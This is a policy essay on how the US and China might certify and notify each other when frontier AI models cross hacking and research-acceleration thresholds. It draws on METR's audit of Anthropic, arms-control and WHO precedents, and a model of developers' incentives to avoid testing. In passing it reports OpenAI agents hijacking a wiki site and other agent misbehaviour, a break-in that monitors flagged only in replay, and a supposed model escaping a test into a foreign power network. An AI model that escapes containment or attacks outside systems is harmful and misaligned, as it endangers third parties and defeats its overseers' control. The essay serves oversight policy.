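| Certifier | Access needed | Likely speed | Who would believe it | Secrets it would see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | None beyond what it has | Days | Most people if it reports a crossing, few if it denies one | Only its own |
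| The developer's national institute | The model with its safeguards off, and test records | Weeks | Its own government and allies | The model's weaknesses and some company methods |
| An independent auditor | The same, plus staff and internal data | Months, or weeks if already in place | The public, and perhaps foreign governments | Potentially almost everything |
| The two states together | Supervised use of the model with agreed tests | Months at first | Both governments | The model's abilities and each side's testing skill |
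| An international body | Test records, or the model itself through several laboratories | Weeks, after years of setting up | Most governments | Depends on whether it handles models or only data |

A developer's report that its own model has crossed a threshold is some evidence that it has, because the report could lead regulators to delay the product. It isn't conclusive, since the company may also want to impress investors, but believing a false report of hacking ability would mostly lead to some unnecessary security fixes. A developer's statement that its model has not crossed a threshold deserves much less trust, because that answer lets the company carry on.

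Before the September talks, the United States suggested that American and Chinese developers might "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks, according to Reuters, as cited by the Center for American Progress. The Center thought self-policing was insufficient. Self-policing might still produce notices of the threshold crossings that companies were willing to admit, but it would do little about the others.

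A national institute can repeat a company's test without sharing the company's commercial interests, but it has political interests. In April 2026, the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluations. A Chinese official could reasonably ask whether the White House had influenced a CAISI certificate. CAISI has also assessed Chinese companies' models, and the Asia Society thinks its link to these sometimes politicized assessments makes it an awkward diplomatic counterpart.

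The NSA would have even more trouble persuading Beijing. Its director also leads US Cyber Command, so the person certifying that an American model could break into banks would command forces that might want to use it. He might also prefer that Chinese banks didn't repair the flaws it exploits. A finding about a Chinese model from the Ministry of State Security would raise the same doubts.

An institute in a third country might do better. Britain's institute has a lot of experience with American models, but Beijing would see it as close to Washington. Singapore's would look more neutral, though an American company might still be unwilling to send it a model with the safeguards off.

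### METR inside Anthropic

The best evidence on what an independent auditor can do comes from METR's examination, in autumn 2026, of whether AI had sped up Anthropic's own research. This bears on Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which is harder to test than hacking ability because no single experiment can show that progress has doubled.

*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 employees. They saw scores for internal models, training metrics, figures for the computing power used in different kinds of training, and forecasts for a future model, according to a METR list quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

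This access was unusual but limited. According to Brinsa, Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received direct access to the unreleased models. Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. In effect, METR reviewed the company's records and questioned its staff but did not repeat its tests.

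METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Well-specified tasks are those that software or another model can grade, which excludes much ordinary research work. The main measurement was a company index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

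The estimate depended on choices that another auditor might have made differently. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR suggested that Anthropic's past scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. A certifier who had to say whether progress had doubled would have had to decide how much each of these possibilities mattered.

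The cause of the speed-up was harder still to establish. METR attributed perhaps 80% of it to help from AI, with substantial uncertainty. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. But Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers get more done with AI will also want more computing power for their experiments. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

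(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Labour would have to grow about 3.5-fold to double the rate of progress if research compute stayed fixed, but would only have to double if research compute doubled too. Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration after allowing for the extra compute. Anthropic's threshold requires only that automated research is plausibly a substantial cause, so it could be met on either estimate. Under a rule that required AI to be the main cause, the result would depend on which estimate was used.

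#### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information before METR published, and it removed most of the evidence that the auditors had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports the company's explanation that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and state whether its findings depended on that material.

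The missing material included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts. A reader would need this material to settle the disagreement with Tadepalli, but it is also what a competitor would most want. Anthropic's reason for hiding it from American companies applies more strongly to Chinese ones. The Chinese government would therefore have received a conclusion without the evidence behind it, from two or three Americans it had no part in choosing.

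The problem is less severe for hacking. To show that a model broke into a network, an auditor can report the tasks, the number of successes and the tools the model had, without revealing how the company trained it. But evidence that a company's research is speeding up consists largely of facts about how it does research. An independent auditor would therefore be more convincing to foreign governments about a hacking threshold than about a research-speed threshold.

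#### Why an outside reader still helped

METR also compared the private and public versions of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it judged that the public report "overall understates" how much the company was speeding up, according to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. A foreign government relying on the public report would have thought the threshold was further away than the company privately estimated.

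METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's reasoning in more detail in May. It agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found the evidence in the company's February report inadequate to establish this. The report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion mainly because of evidence that appeared after the report was first released, including METR's own tests of the model.

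That review shows why it matters whether the auditor can test the model. An auditor who has only the company's documents can find a miscounted answer but may not have a better result to replace it with. In the hacking example, an auditor with the model and a copy of the network could run the attack again.

Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, reached a firmer verdict than the official one. After reading her colleagues' assessment alongside Anthropic's policy, she thought the company had already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Five days after the assessment appeared, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It is unclear whether METR's work influenced that decision, but for purposes of notification, Anthropic still determined that the threshold had been crossed.

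#### Auditors by invitation and by law

METR takes no payment from developers, but they give it free access and tokens. One member of METR's Anthropic team had declined a job offer from the company, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Bot Mutiny reports that METR also acknowledged that criticizing redactions might affect its future access. Even honest auditors have to consider this risk when a company can stop inviting them.

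In mid-October, while the assessment was still under way, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's and was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company. It also mentions the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The 11 weeks METR needed in the autumn would be much too slow for a notice about hacking, but auditors already inside the company could follow a test as it happens.

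An Illinois law that takes effect in January 2027 will require large developers to undergo independent audits every year from January 2028, rather than leaving them to decide whether to invite an auditor. This should make it harder for developers to avoid a critical auditor altogether, but choosing a lenient one may be just as easy.

Yearly audits, however, are too infrequent to certify crossings promptly. If models cross thresholds at random points in the year, the average wait for the next audit is six months. By then, people may be able to download a model of similar ability. The audits would be better used to check whether a company had tested its models properly and reported what it found. That would make the company's statements that no model had crossed a threshold easier to believe.

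### Could the two governments test together?

The CCTV post from around the start of September 2026, which called for American companies to be investigated and audited first, also raised joint testing and possible regulation of "capabilities that could genuinely cause serious harm". Another of its conditions was that Washington publish the purposes, scope and rules of the mechanisms it uses to identify dangerous models.

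The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has mostly met these conditions, but that is too generous on the last one, since the administration has kept its framework secret and classified the tests. The Illinois audits won't begin for another year, and nobody has promised to send the results to Beijing. Still, Beijing's mention of joint testing suggests it is open to some scrutiny, even if it raised the subject partly to embarrass Washington.

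Rivals have measured each other's weapons before, during the Cold War. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. They then argued for years about the size of explosions near the limit, because estimates from distant seismic stations depended on assumptions about the rock. In August and September 1988, each side let the other's scientists measure one explosion at its test site with their own instruments. The limit entered into force two years later, with new rules for verification.

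In an AI version, Chinese testers could use an American model under supervision, on tasks both sides had agreed on beforehand. This would be very persuasive to the two governments, but it would reveal much more than an explosion did. A Chinese tester who got the model to break into a network would leave knowing how to do it. Chinese developers might use the outputs to train their own models by distillation, which Washington already accuses them of doing. The choice of tasks could also show each side which weaknesses the other knew about.

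Both countries' institutes could begin more safely by running the same tests on a model that anyone can download, such as one of the leading Chinese ones, and comparing results. Neither would have anything to hide about the model, and any difference would come from the tests or from how hard each side tried. If the model completed 23 of 40 tasks for one team and only 12 for the other, they could find out why before the same disagreement arose over a secret model.

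Each government could then apply the shared method to its own companies and send the other its results. Neither could be sure that the other had reported honestly, but both would know what a reported score meant. Tests are most realistic for hacking, but the Asia Society suggests that biological and nuclear risks might be easier to discuss than cyber, because neither government wants such weapons to spread to third parties, while American complaints about Chinese hacking make cyber especially sensitive.

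### Lessons from chemical weapons and nuclear tests

If an international body certified that a threshold had been crossed, the two governments might not have to trust each other's officials. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), for example, has laboratories identify suspicious substances, while the organisation that monitors for nuclear tests gives governments data and leaves them to judge it.

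#### Laboratories that check one another

The OPCW relies on a network of designated laboratories that belong to its member states, including the United States and China. Laboratories gain this designation by identifying chemicals correctly in regular proficiency tests, and can lose it if they make mistakes. When inspectors send samples off-site for analysis, at least two designated laboratories examine them. The OPCW includes control samples, whose contents it knows, to check the laboratories' work.

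In March 2018, somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. At Britain's request, the OPCW took samples there and sent them to four laboratories. About three weeks later, it confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical but did not name a culprit. Russia still disputed the case, and its foreign minister emphasized that one laboratory had reported another substance. The OPCW explained that this substance came from a control sample.

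National AI institutes could earn designation in a similar way. An organiser might train a model to have a hidden hacking ability, send it to all the institutes, and see which ones found it. This would test their skill at elicitation (drawing out what a model can do), which is usually the weak point. Two designated institutes from different countries could then examine a disputed model, and a finding they agreed on would be more credible than one from either institute alone.

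Chemical samples are easier to share than AI models, however. A laboratory can identify a nerve agent from a minute quantity, but whoever receives a model's weights has the whole model. The developer could keep the weights and let the institutes use the model remotely, but the institutes would then need assurance that it was the right model and that the developer had not weakened it. The developer would also see every question they asked.

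#### Data without a verdict

The Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs about 300 monitoring stations and laboratories around the world. They record seismic waves, underwater sound, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. The CTBTO sends governments the data along with its own analysis, but the treaty leaves each state to make the final judgment about what happened. The monitoring works even though the treaty has never entered into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it.

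When North Korea tested a nuclear device in February 2013, governments knew the time, place and strength of the explosion within hours. The seismic data could not prove that it was nuclear, and a station in Japan did not detect radioactive gases consistent with the test until 55 days later. Governments did not have to wait for that evidence or negotiate a common verdict before responding.

An AI body that worked this way would collect test records in a standard form, covering the tasks, the successes, the token budget, the scaffolding and whether the safeguards were on. It would not have to rule on whether 23 successes out of 40 meant that the model had crossed the threshold. Washington could treat the result as borderline and Beijing could treat it as an emergency, but both would have the same facts. The body would also need less access than an auditor like METR, because it would not judge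 how the company had made its model.

The obvious weakness is that nothing detects an unreleased model's abilities from outside the way a seismic station detects an explosion, whether or not the country responsible cooperates. The body could test models already on sale or available to download, but for the rest it would depend on records from developers and their governments. Someone would have to check that those records were complete, most plausibly an auditor inside the company.

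Finding a host for the body would also be hard. In 2026 China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization, which the Center for American Progress describes as China's answer to a US-led supply-chain initiative. The United States is unlikely to send sensitive test records there, and China would be just as wary of a body made up of American allies.

For a warning, though, the CTBTO's approach requires less agreement than a certificate does. If the company's records show that its model broke into a well-defended network in most of its attempts, Chinese banks can start looking for the same weaknesses even if no one has certified that the model crossed the threshold. The company could send those records on day 157, and an institute could repeat the test while the banks searched.

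## Why might a developer or a government choose not to look?

Certificates and data exchanges both depend on someone running the test. The company in the running example could have skipped the break-in test, or set a low token limit and stopped when the model failed. It could then have truthfully told Washington that it did not know of any threshold being crossed. Officials in Washington could also have deliberately avoided asking.

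A developer might choose not to look because it has seen the Trump administration keep Anthropic's Mythos and Fable off the market, and because it may have to add safeguards before releasing a model that crosses the threshold. An agreement with Beijing would give government officials a new reason not to look, since they might have to pass on whatever they learned.

Sometimes a dangerous capability is discovered late for an honest reason, such as nobody having thought of the right scaffold. But a developer or government may also deliberately avoid the test, or keep it easy, because the result could harm its interests.

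### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

Suppose, for illustration, that the company thinks there is a 30% chance that a proper test would show its model has crossed the threshold. The test costs $2 million. If the model has crossed the threshold, knowing this is worth $20 million to the company because it can strengthen its safeguards before something goes wrong. Disclosing the crossing costs the company $100 million in delays, restrictions and lost customers.

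If the company may keep a crossing to itself, testing is worth

0.3 × 20 − 2 = 4.

If it must disclose what it finds, testing is worth

0.3 × (20 − 100) − 2 = −26.

The duty to notify covers only what a company knows, so a company can comply by not finding out. A government might respond by fining companies that don't test. If it catches half of them, each pays half the fine on average. That average has to exceed 26 to deter them, so the fine has to exceed 52.

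The results change a good deal with the assumptions.

| Case | Value of testing without a duty | Value with a duty | Fine needed if half are caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case, 30% chance of a crossing | 4 | −26 | More than 52 |
| Company already suspects a crossing, 80% chance | 14 | −66 | More than 132 |
| Company expects to find nothing, 2% chance | −1.6 | −3.6 | More than 7.2 |
| 30% chance, but disclosure costs only 10 | 4 | 1 | None |

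The 80% case is the most worrying because a company that already suspects a crossing has the most to gain from testing if it can keep the result private, and the most to lose if it can't. A fine large enough to persuade an ordinary company to test would not be enough here. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2020) studies a similar problem with people selling assets. When owners know more than buyers before they investigate, compulsory disclosure no longer gives the best outcome, and under some conditions voluntary disclosure does better.

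The company could also test its model and then hide that it crossed the threshold, which would save the company 100. If regulators would catch this half the time, the penalty for hiding must exceed 200 to deter it. Hiding a result is probably easier to catch than not testing, though, because a test leaves files and witnesses.

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) presents a general version of the argument. In the model, firms can pay to learn how much harm their products cause. Without a duty to disclose, a firm announces good news and keeps quiet about bad news. Customers are only somewhat suspicious of silent firms, because some never tested and have nothing to hide.

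The same would be true of a foreign government watching AI companies. Suppose there are 100 models, each with a 30% chance of having crossed a threshold, and developers test 50 of them. They find 15 crossings, which they hide, and announce the other 35 results. That leaves 65 models with no announced result, and 30 of these (15 tested and 15 untested), or 46%, have crossed the threshold. If a duty to disclose existed and everyone obeyed it, only the untested models would have no announced result, and the figure would fall to 30%. The duty therefore discourages testing in two ways, because a developer that finds a crossing must disclose it, and one that doesn't test looks less suspicious than it would without the duty.

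*The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite 1984; journal version 1985) describes a starker effect, because in its model testing costs nothing. If disclosure is voluntary, buyers assume that a silent seller is hiding something, so the seller tests and publishes the results. If disclosure is compulsory, the seller can leave the product untested, and buyers have no reason to think it knows anything bad.

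Some economic models support compulsory disclosure. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that sellers who can keep quiet have too much incentive to investigate, and that requiring them to disclose is socially desirable. Much depends on whether the information is useful to society or is "mere foreknowledge", which only helps one party get a better price. News that an AI model can break into networks is useful because banks can repair theirs, so the worry with AI is too little investigation.

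Polinsky and Shavell's model is a poor argument for making notices of crossings voluntary. In the model, voluntary disclosure can be better because companies test more and so produce more good news, which helps customers choose. But foreign governments need the bad news, which companies in the model never volunteer. A voluntary rule might lead to many more tests without producing a single warning. Its main benefit would be that companies that found crossings privately might improve their own safeguards.

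Polinsky and Shavell also note that if a government could perfectly regulate how much firms investigate, it should require them to disclose what they find. But regulators rarely know enough to regulate investigation that well.

### Governments that would rather not know

A government has more to gain and more to lose than a developer does from looking. If the US government knew that a model had a hacking ability, officials could protect American power grids, and the NSA might want to use the model. But telling China about it could reduce the American lead in AI, which President Trump has said he wants to preserve.

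A government can also choose which of its offices learns about a model's dangerous capabilities. If an agreement covered findings by CAISI, the civilian testing centre, officials could leave the important tests to the NSA. If it covered findings by any federal agency, they could leave some information with the state of California, whose emergency office receives developers' summaries of risks from internal use. Beijing could do something similar by never deciding which ministry is responsible for evaluating dangerous capabilities. Rivalry between agencies can have the same effect even if neither government is trying to avoid knowing.

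Requiring the government to notify foreign governments would also affect what companies tell it. CAISI's testing is voluntary, so if any test could lead to a notification to Beijing, a company might give CAISI less access or wait until just before release to provide it. American defenders would then lose information too, and both governments could end up knowing less than they would without the requirement.

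It is hard to say what a government "knows" when one agency can know something that another doesn't. A diplomat could truthfully deny knowing that a model had crossed the threshold, even if someone at the NSA had confirmed it that morning. A rule could count what any agency knows, including the intelligence services, but no government is likely to let a rival check what its agencies know.

### Disease outbreaks and the Omicron travel bans

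The World Health Organization (WHO) has dealt with this problem for decades. Its older rules required countries to report only a few diseases, including cholera and plague, and governments often stayed silent because they feared losing trade and tourism. After China was slow to report SARS in 2003, the WHO's members revised the International Health Regulations in 2005 to cover almost any event that may become an international emergency.

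Under the revised rules, national authorities should assess reports of urgent events within 48 hours. If the assessment shows that an event may be an international emergency, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours. A few diseases always require notice, including smallpox and any new subtype of human influenza. For other events, officials use a decision instrument with four questions:

- Is the public health impact serious?
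- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

Two yes answers are enough to require notice. The instrument doesn't depend on final laboratory confirmation, so it is much faster than the certificates proposed for AI. The fourth question is awkward because it makes the threat of being shut out by other countries a reason to report, when that threat is also a major reason for keeping quiet.

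The regulations also try to stop governments from choosing not to look. They require every country to build a basic capacity to detect outbreaks, and they let the WHO follow up reports from other sources by asking the government concerned to verify them. The capacity requirement has worked poorly. Most countries missed the original 2012 deadline, and the WHO could not penalize them.

In November 2021, South African scientists noticed an unusual variant of the COVID-19 virus, sequenced it, and reported it to the WHO on 24 November, which is what the International Health Regulations are supposed to encourage. The WHO named it Omicron two days later. By then Britain had suspended flights from South Africa and several of its neighbours, and the United States and the European Union soon imposed their own restrictions. South Africa's foreign ministry likened the bans to punishing the country for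 being good at detecting variants. Dutch laboratories later found Omicron in samples taken before South Africa's report, so the variant was already in Europe when the bans began.

The regulations require countries that impose such restrictions to give the WHO their reasons, but countries face no penalty if those reasons are weak. A government that wants to look decisive at home therefore risks little by closing its airports.

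It is less clear that the travel bans discouraged anyone from looking. South African scientists kept sequencing, and in April 2022 they reported two more variants, BA.4 and BA.5. They had strong reasons to continue, because their laboratories already did important work on HIV and tuberculosis and their country needed to know what was infecting its people. South Africa may have gained more from finding new variants than it lost by reporting them.

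Other evidence suggests that penalties do matter. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (2014), by Ramanan Laxminarayan, Julian Reif and Anup Malani, examines reports of meningitis from 54 African countries between 1966 and 2002. After an outbreak linked to the 1987 pilgrimage to Mecca, pilgrims faced stricter vaccination requirements. Fewer countries then reported meningitis, and the fall was largest among countries that had previously reported relatively few cases. After 1996, when a new international scheme started supplying vaccines to countries that reported outbreaks, more of the countries that had not been reporting meningitis began to do so.

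That study can't show whether governments hid cases they knew about or stopped looking for them, and other things changed in Africa over those 36 years. But the two changes moved reporting in the directions the theory predicts. The vaccine scheme is a useful precedent because it rewarded countries for reporting and didn't just punish silence. An AI agreement might offer a similar reward, such as help repairing weaknesses a model had found.

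### Signs of thin or late testing in AI

No AI developer currently has to fear that its government will report a threshold crossing to a rival country. Some companies have skimped on testing for other reasons, but the evidence so far can't show whether this fear would lead them to do the same.

In 2024, OpenAI employees warned that the company had rushed the safety testing of its latest model, and five senators asked it for answers, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*. In spring 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before it published a report on the model's safety tests. OpenAI published no such report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. When a report is late, outsiders can't tell whether the testing was late too.

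Months before the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. These details come from a letter that 20 House Democrats sent to OpenAI on 29 October, which cited The New York Times and was reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

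On the day of the letter, OpenAI said that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. Trouble is easier to detect in a replay than in real life, because engineers who build a monitor after an incident know what kind to expect. But the result suggests that better monitoring would have given the company a chance to stop the attack.

The executives' reported reply suggests they were in a hurry and gives no sign that they feared what monitoring would find. If delay raised the cost of testing in the invented example from 2 to 7, testing would be worth 0.3 × 20 − 7 = −1, and the company would skip it even with no duty to disclose. A notification rule would add to companies' existing reasons not to test.

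OpenAI has also been slow to disclose what it did know. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, reports that the company knew for months that its agents had hijacked a German wiki site, but said so only after independent researchers revealed it. The company has conceded that it needs clearer standards for disclosure. By early October it had alerted more than 100 organizations to misbehaviour by its agents, which may be a sign that it had begun to look much harder.

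### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. People who think AI companies punish staff for finding problems often cite the case, but the public facts are incomplete and the two sides disagree about most of them.

OpenAI said of the safety researchers it fired that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). The company called this a breach of trust and denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out. According to the House Democrats' letter, OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the nonprofit Redwood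 Research. Bloomberg reported that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a company would have good reason to protect.

The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. The letter describes internal policies for that investigation as "being developed in real time". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said that the company's stated reason for firing him was the way he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job.

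Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, board members and senior executives knew about this work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang's case seems quite different. She had access to an executive's email for recruiting, asked the IT department to remove that access, and later opened a sensitive message by accident. She says she reported this within minutes. All three deny leaking a story about new model architectures to the press.

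Outsiders can't settle who is right without knowing what the three shared. OpenAI has not published its evidence, and the researchers naturally chose which facts to emphasize. The case is only weak evidence that OpenAI avoids finding threshold crossings. As far as anyone has said, none of the three was dismissed for running a capability test or reporting its result. OpenAI had also invited METR in, though only for six days.

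The effect on other employees may matter more for notification. Korbak and colleagues feared that the firings would leave staff unsure what they could safely say inside the company and to outside experts. That could happen even if the firings were entirely justified. An engineer who suspects that a model has crossed a threshold might avoid running the extra test, or avoid discussing the result with anyone who could confirm it. OpenAI could reduce the damage by setting out how employees may work with outside safety groups, as the researchers asked.

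### Remedies and how they can fail

If a duty discourages testing, a regulator can respond by requiring tests. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them. But a regulator has to specify what counts as a test, and companies may then do only that. Polinsky and Shavell give two examples from American product rules. Bicycle makers must test their brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is toxic.

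A rule might require AI companies to run a hacking test without specifying the token budget. A company could then comply using a small budget and fail to detect that its model had crossed the threshold. Letting companies design their own tests may be no better. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2018), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, found that sellers who choose their own tests are likely to favour simple pass/fail ones, and that a higher certification standard could improve matters. A notification rule could at least require companies to record how much effort they put into testing.

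Governments can also reduce what a company loses by disclosing a crossing. In American aviation, pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a fine or suspension. An AI regulator might promise not to fine a company for a crossing that it reported promptly. In the invented example, suppose this reduces the cost of disclosure from 100 to 40. Testing is then worth 0.3 × (20 − 40) − 2 = −8, which is still negative because the company expects delays and lost customers. The cost would have to fall below about 13 before the company tested without any threat of a fine. But a fine above 16 would now be enough to make it test, compared with 52 in the original case.

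Separating the notice from restrictions would do more to encourage looking. A government could agree that a notice would not by itself delay a release or lead to export controls. But officials who learn that a model can break into banks will want to act, and often should. Omicron showed that promises of restraint are unreliable when voters are frightened, and a rival government's promise would be even less reliable.

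A more realistic version would keep the restrictions but apply them no matter who discovers the ability. The company would then face the same safeguards whether it found the ability itself or a customer found it six months later, so not looking would only delay them. It might even make them harder to add, because millions of people could already be using the model by then. This works only if somebody else is likely to find the ability, which is more plausible for hacking than for weapons work.

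Whistleblowers can help where fines work badly, because an employee may know that the company skipped a test or deliberately made it easy. In 2024, current and former OpenAI employees asked AI companies to let staff raise concerns with the public without fear of retaliation, according to The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024). But Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI, quoted by Nolan, said that California protects people who report to the government, to law enforcement or inside their company, but not those who go to private groups or the press. He also thought that disclosures to outside safety groups probably shouldn't have legal protection.

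A channel for whistleblowers to report to their own government might be enough for a notification rule, provided someone there wants to hear the report. An American employee who took the news straight to Beijing would risk prison, and a Chinese employee who told Washington would risk at least as much. If officials at home prefer not to know, the whistleblower has no lawful way to get a usable warning to a foreign government. A channel to a legislature or an independent inspector would make it harder for one agency to suppress the report.

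The remaining option is to presume a crossing whenever a developer can't show an adequate test. Silence would then be suspicious again, which is what makes sellers test in Matthews and Postlewaite's model. In the invented example, an untested model would bring the full cost of 100, while testing would cost 26 on average, so the company would test. Regulators wouldn't have to catch anybody, because the company would have to produce the record. In a related 2011 argument about epidemics, Malani and Laxminarayan found that restrictions based on fear of undetected outbreaks can encourage a country to report, because it then has less to lose by reporting.

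The presumption could fail if its consequences for the company were too mild. A company that lost only 20 by being treated as dangerous would accept that loss to save the 26. Anthropic's cautious release of Claude Opus 4 shows that a company can accept a presumed crossing and still release its model. If a company did this without testing, foreign governments would receive a notice with no test tasks or scores, and after ten such notices they would probably stop reading them. Models from small developers that couldn't afford good tests would also look more dangerous than they were. The presumption would work best for models that had already met a compute threshold, because their developers can afford to test them.

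Making developers pay for any harm would avoid some of these problems. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, when firms must compensate customers however careful they were, a duty to disclose makes no difference and firms still have a reason to learn about the risks. But an attack on a national power grid could cost more than a developer is worth, and victims in China would have trouble collecting from an American company.

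### Would developers test anyway?

The best objection to this argument is that developers have many reasons to test even if no law encourages it. A company needs to know whether its models can break into networks, because they might break into its own. Customers pay for models that can find flaws in software, so developers want to measure and advertise hacking ability. Investors and journalists also notice when a leading company publishes no safety results.

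Some companies' disclosures give this objection some support, because they don't look like the work of companies determined not to know what their models can do. OpenAI published its finding about the biological risk from its o1 models, and Anthropic disclosed the HAWK attack and announced that it had met its research threshold.

In the invented example, these benefits would add a fixed amount to the company's gain from testing, whatever the result. If that amount exceeds 26, the company will test even with a duty to disclose and no fine. The amount may well be that large for hacking.

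The commercial incentive to look is probably much smaller for biological weapons. Customers buy models that are good at biology, but hardly any of them pay to know how well a model could help a novice make a pathogen. The trials that would show this are also among the slowest and most expensive. A developer could run every commercially useful biology test and still avoid finding out.

The companies' openness so far also comes from a period when no notice would go to a rival government. Under the theory, that is when they should test most freely, so it can't show what they would do under a stricter rule. Governments could find out by recording which tests each developer runs, and with what budgets, before a duty to notify begins, and comparing that with what happens afterwards. If the hacking tests continued while the biology trials shrank or stopped, the duty would be the first explanation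 to consider.

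## What would a rival government do with the news?

If the company runs the hacking test and Washington tells Beijing that an unreleased American model can break into well-defended networks, Chinese officials might warn their country's banks. They might also tell their spies which company to steal from. Most likely they would do both, since the officials responsible for banks and those who run spies answer to different ministries.

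### Reasons to tell a rival

The simplest argument for the notice is that Chinese banks could repair their systems before anyone attacked them. This would also help protect Americans, because computer attacks can spread across borders. In *Trump and Xi Should Talk About Worms*, Fei (2026) gives the example of NotPetya, a worm (a program that copies itself from network to network) that Russia released against Ukraine in 2017. It reached at least 2,000 organizations in more than 60 countries, including Russia, and caused over $10 billion in damage. Fei worries that AI will produce worms that change their methods as they spread. A worm that banks in Shanghai couldn't stop might then reach banks in New York.

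A notice might also prevent a misunderstanding. Xiao, of Tsinghua University, writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that one side could easily mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack and have little time to find out before retaliating. Suppose the American model later escapes from a test and turns up in a Chinese power company's network. Officials who had read the notice would know that such an accident was possible, but also that the Americans had the means to do it on purpose. The notice would calm them only if they reasoned that attackers don't usually warn their targets. Xiao wants the two governments to be able to contact each other about incidents, vulnerabilities and unexpected behaviour by advanced models, which comes close to covering a threshold crossing.

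The third argument is that openness makes restraint easier. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady pace. When the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, they race. If it is high, self-interest is enough to make the leader slow down, and in between they may do either. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that stops holding back can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, notices would help by shortening how long a lead stays secret, but they wouldn't produce restraint between governments that both thought the risk was low.

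It is less clear what Beijing would send back. American testers can already download most of the leading Chinese models, so Chinese notices would often be worth less to Washington than American ones would be to Beijing. *The IAEA Solution* describes a different bargain, in which the trailing country gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would avoid bargains for now and have technical experts exchange methods regularly because each side finds it useful, perhaps with a promise to get in touch between meetings if something extraordinary happens. Notices could fit that arrangement, though a government that sent many and received few might soon stop finding the exchange useful.

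### How a notice could backfire

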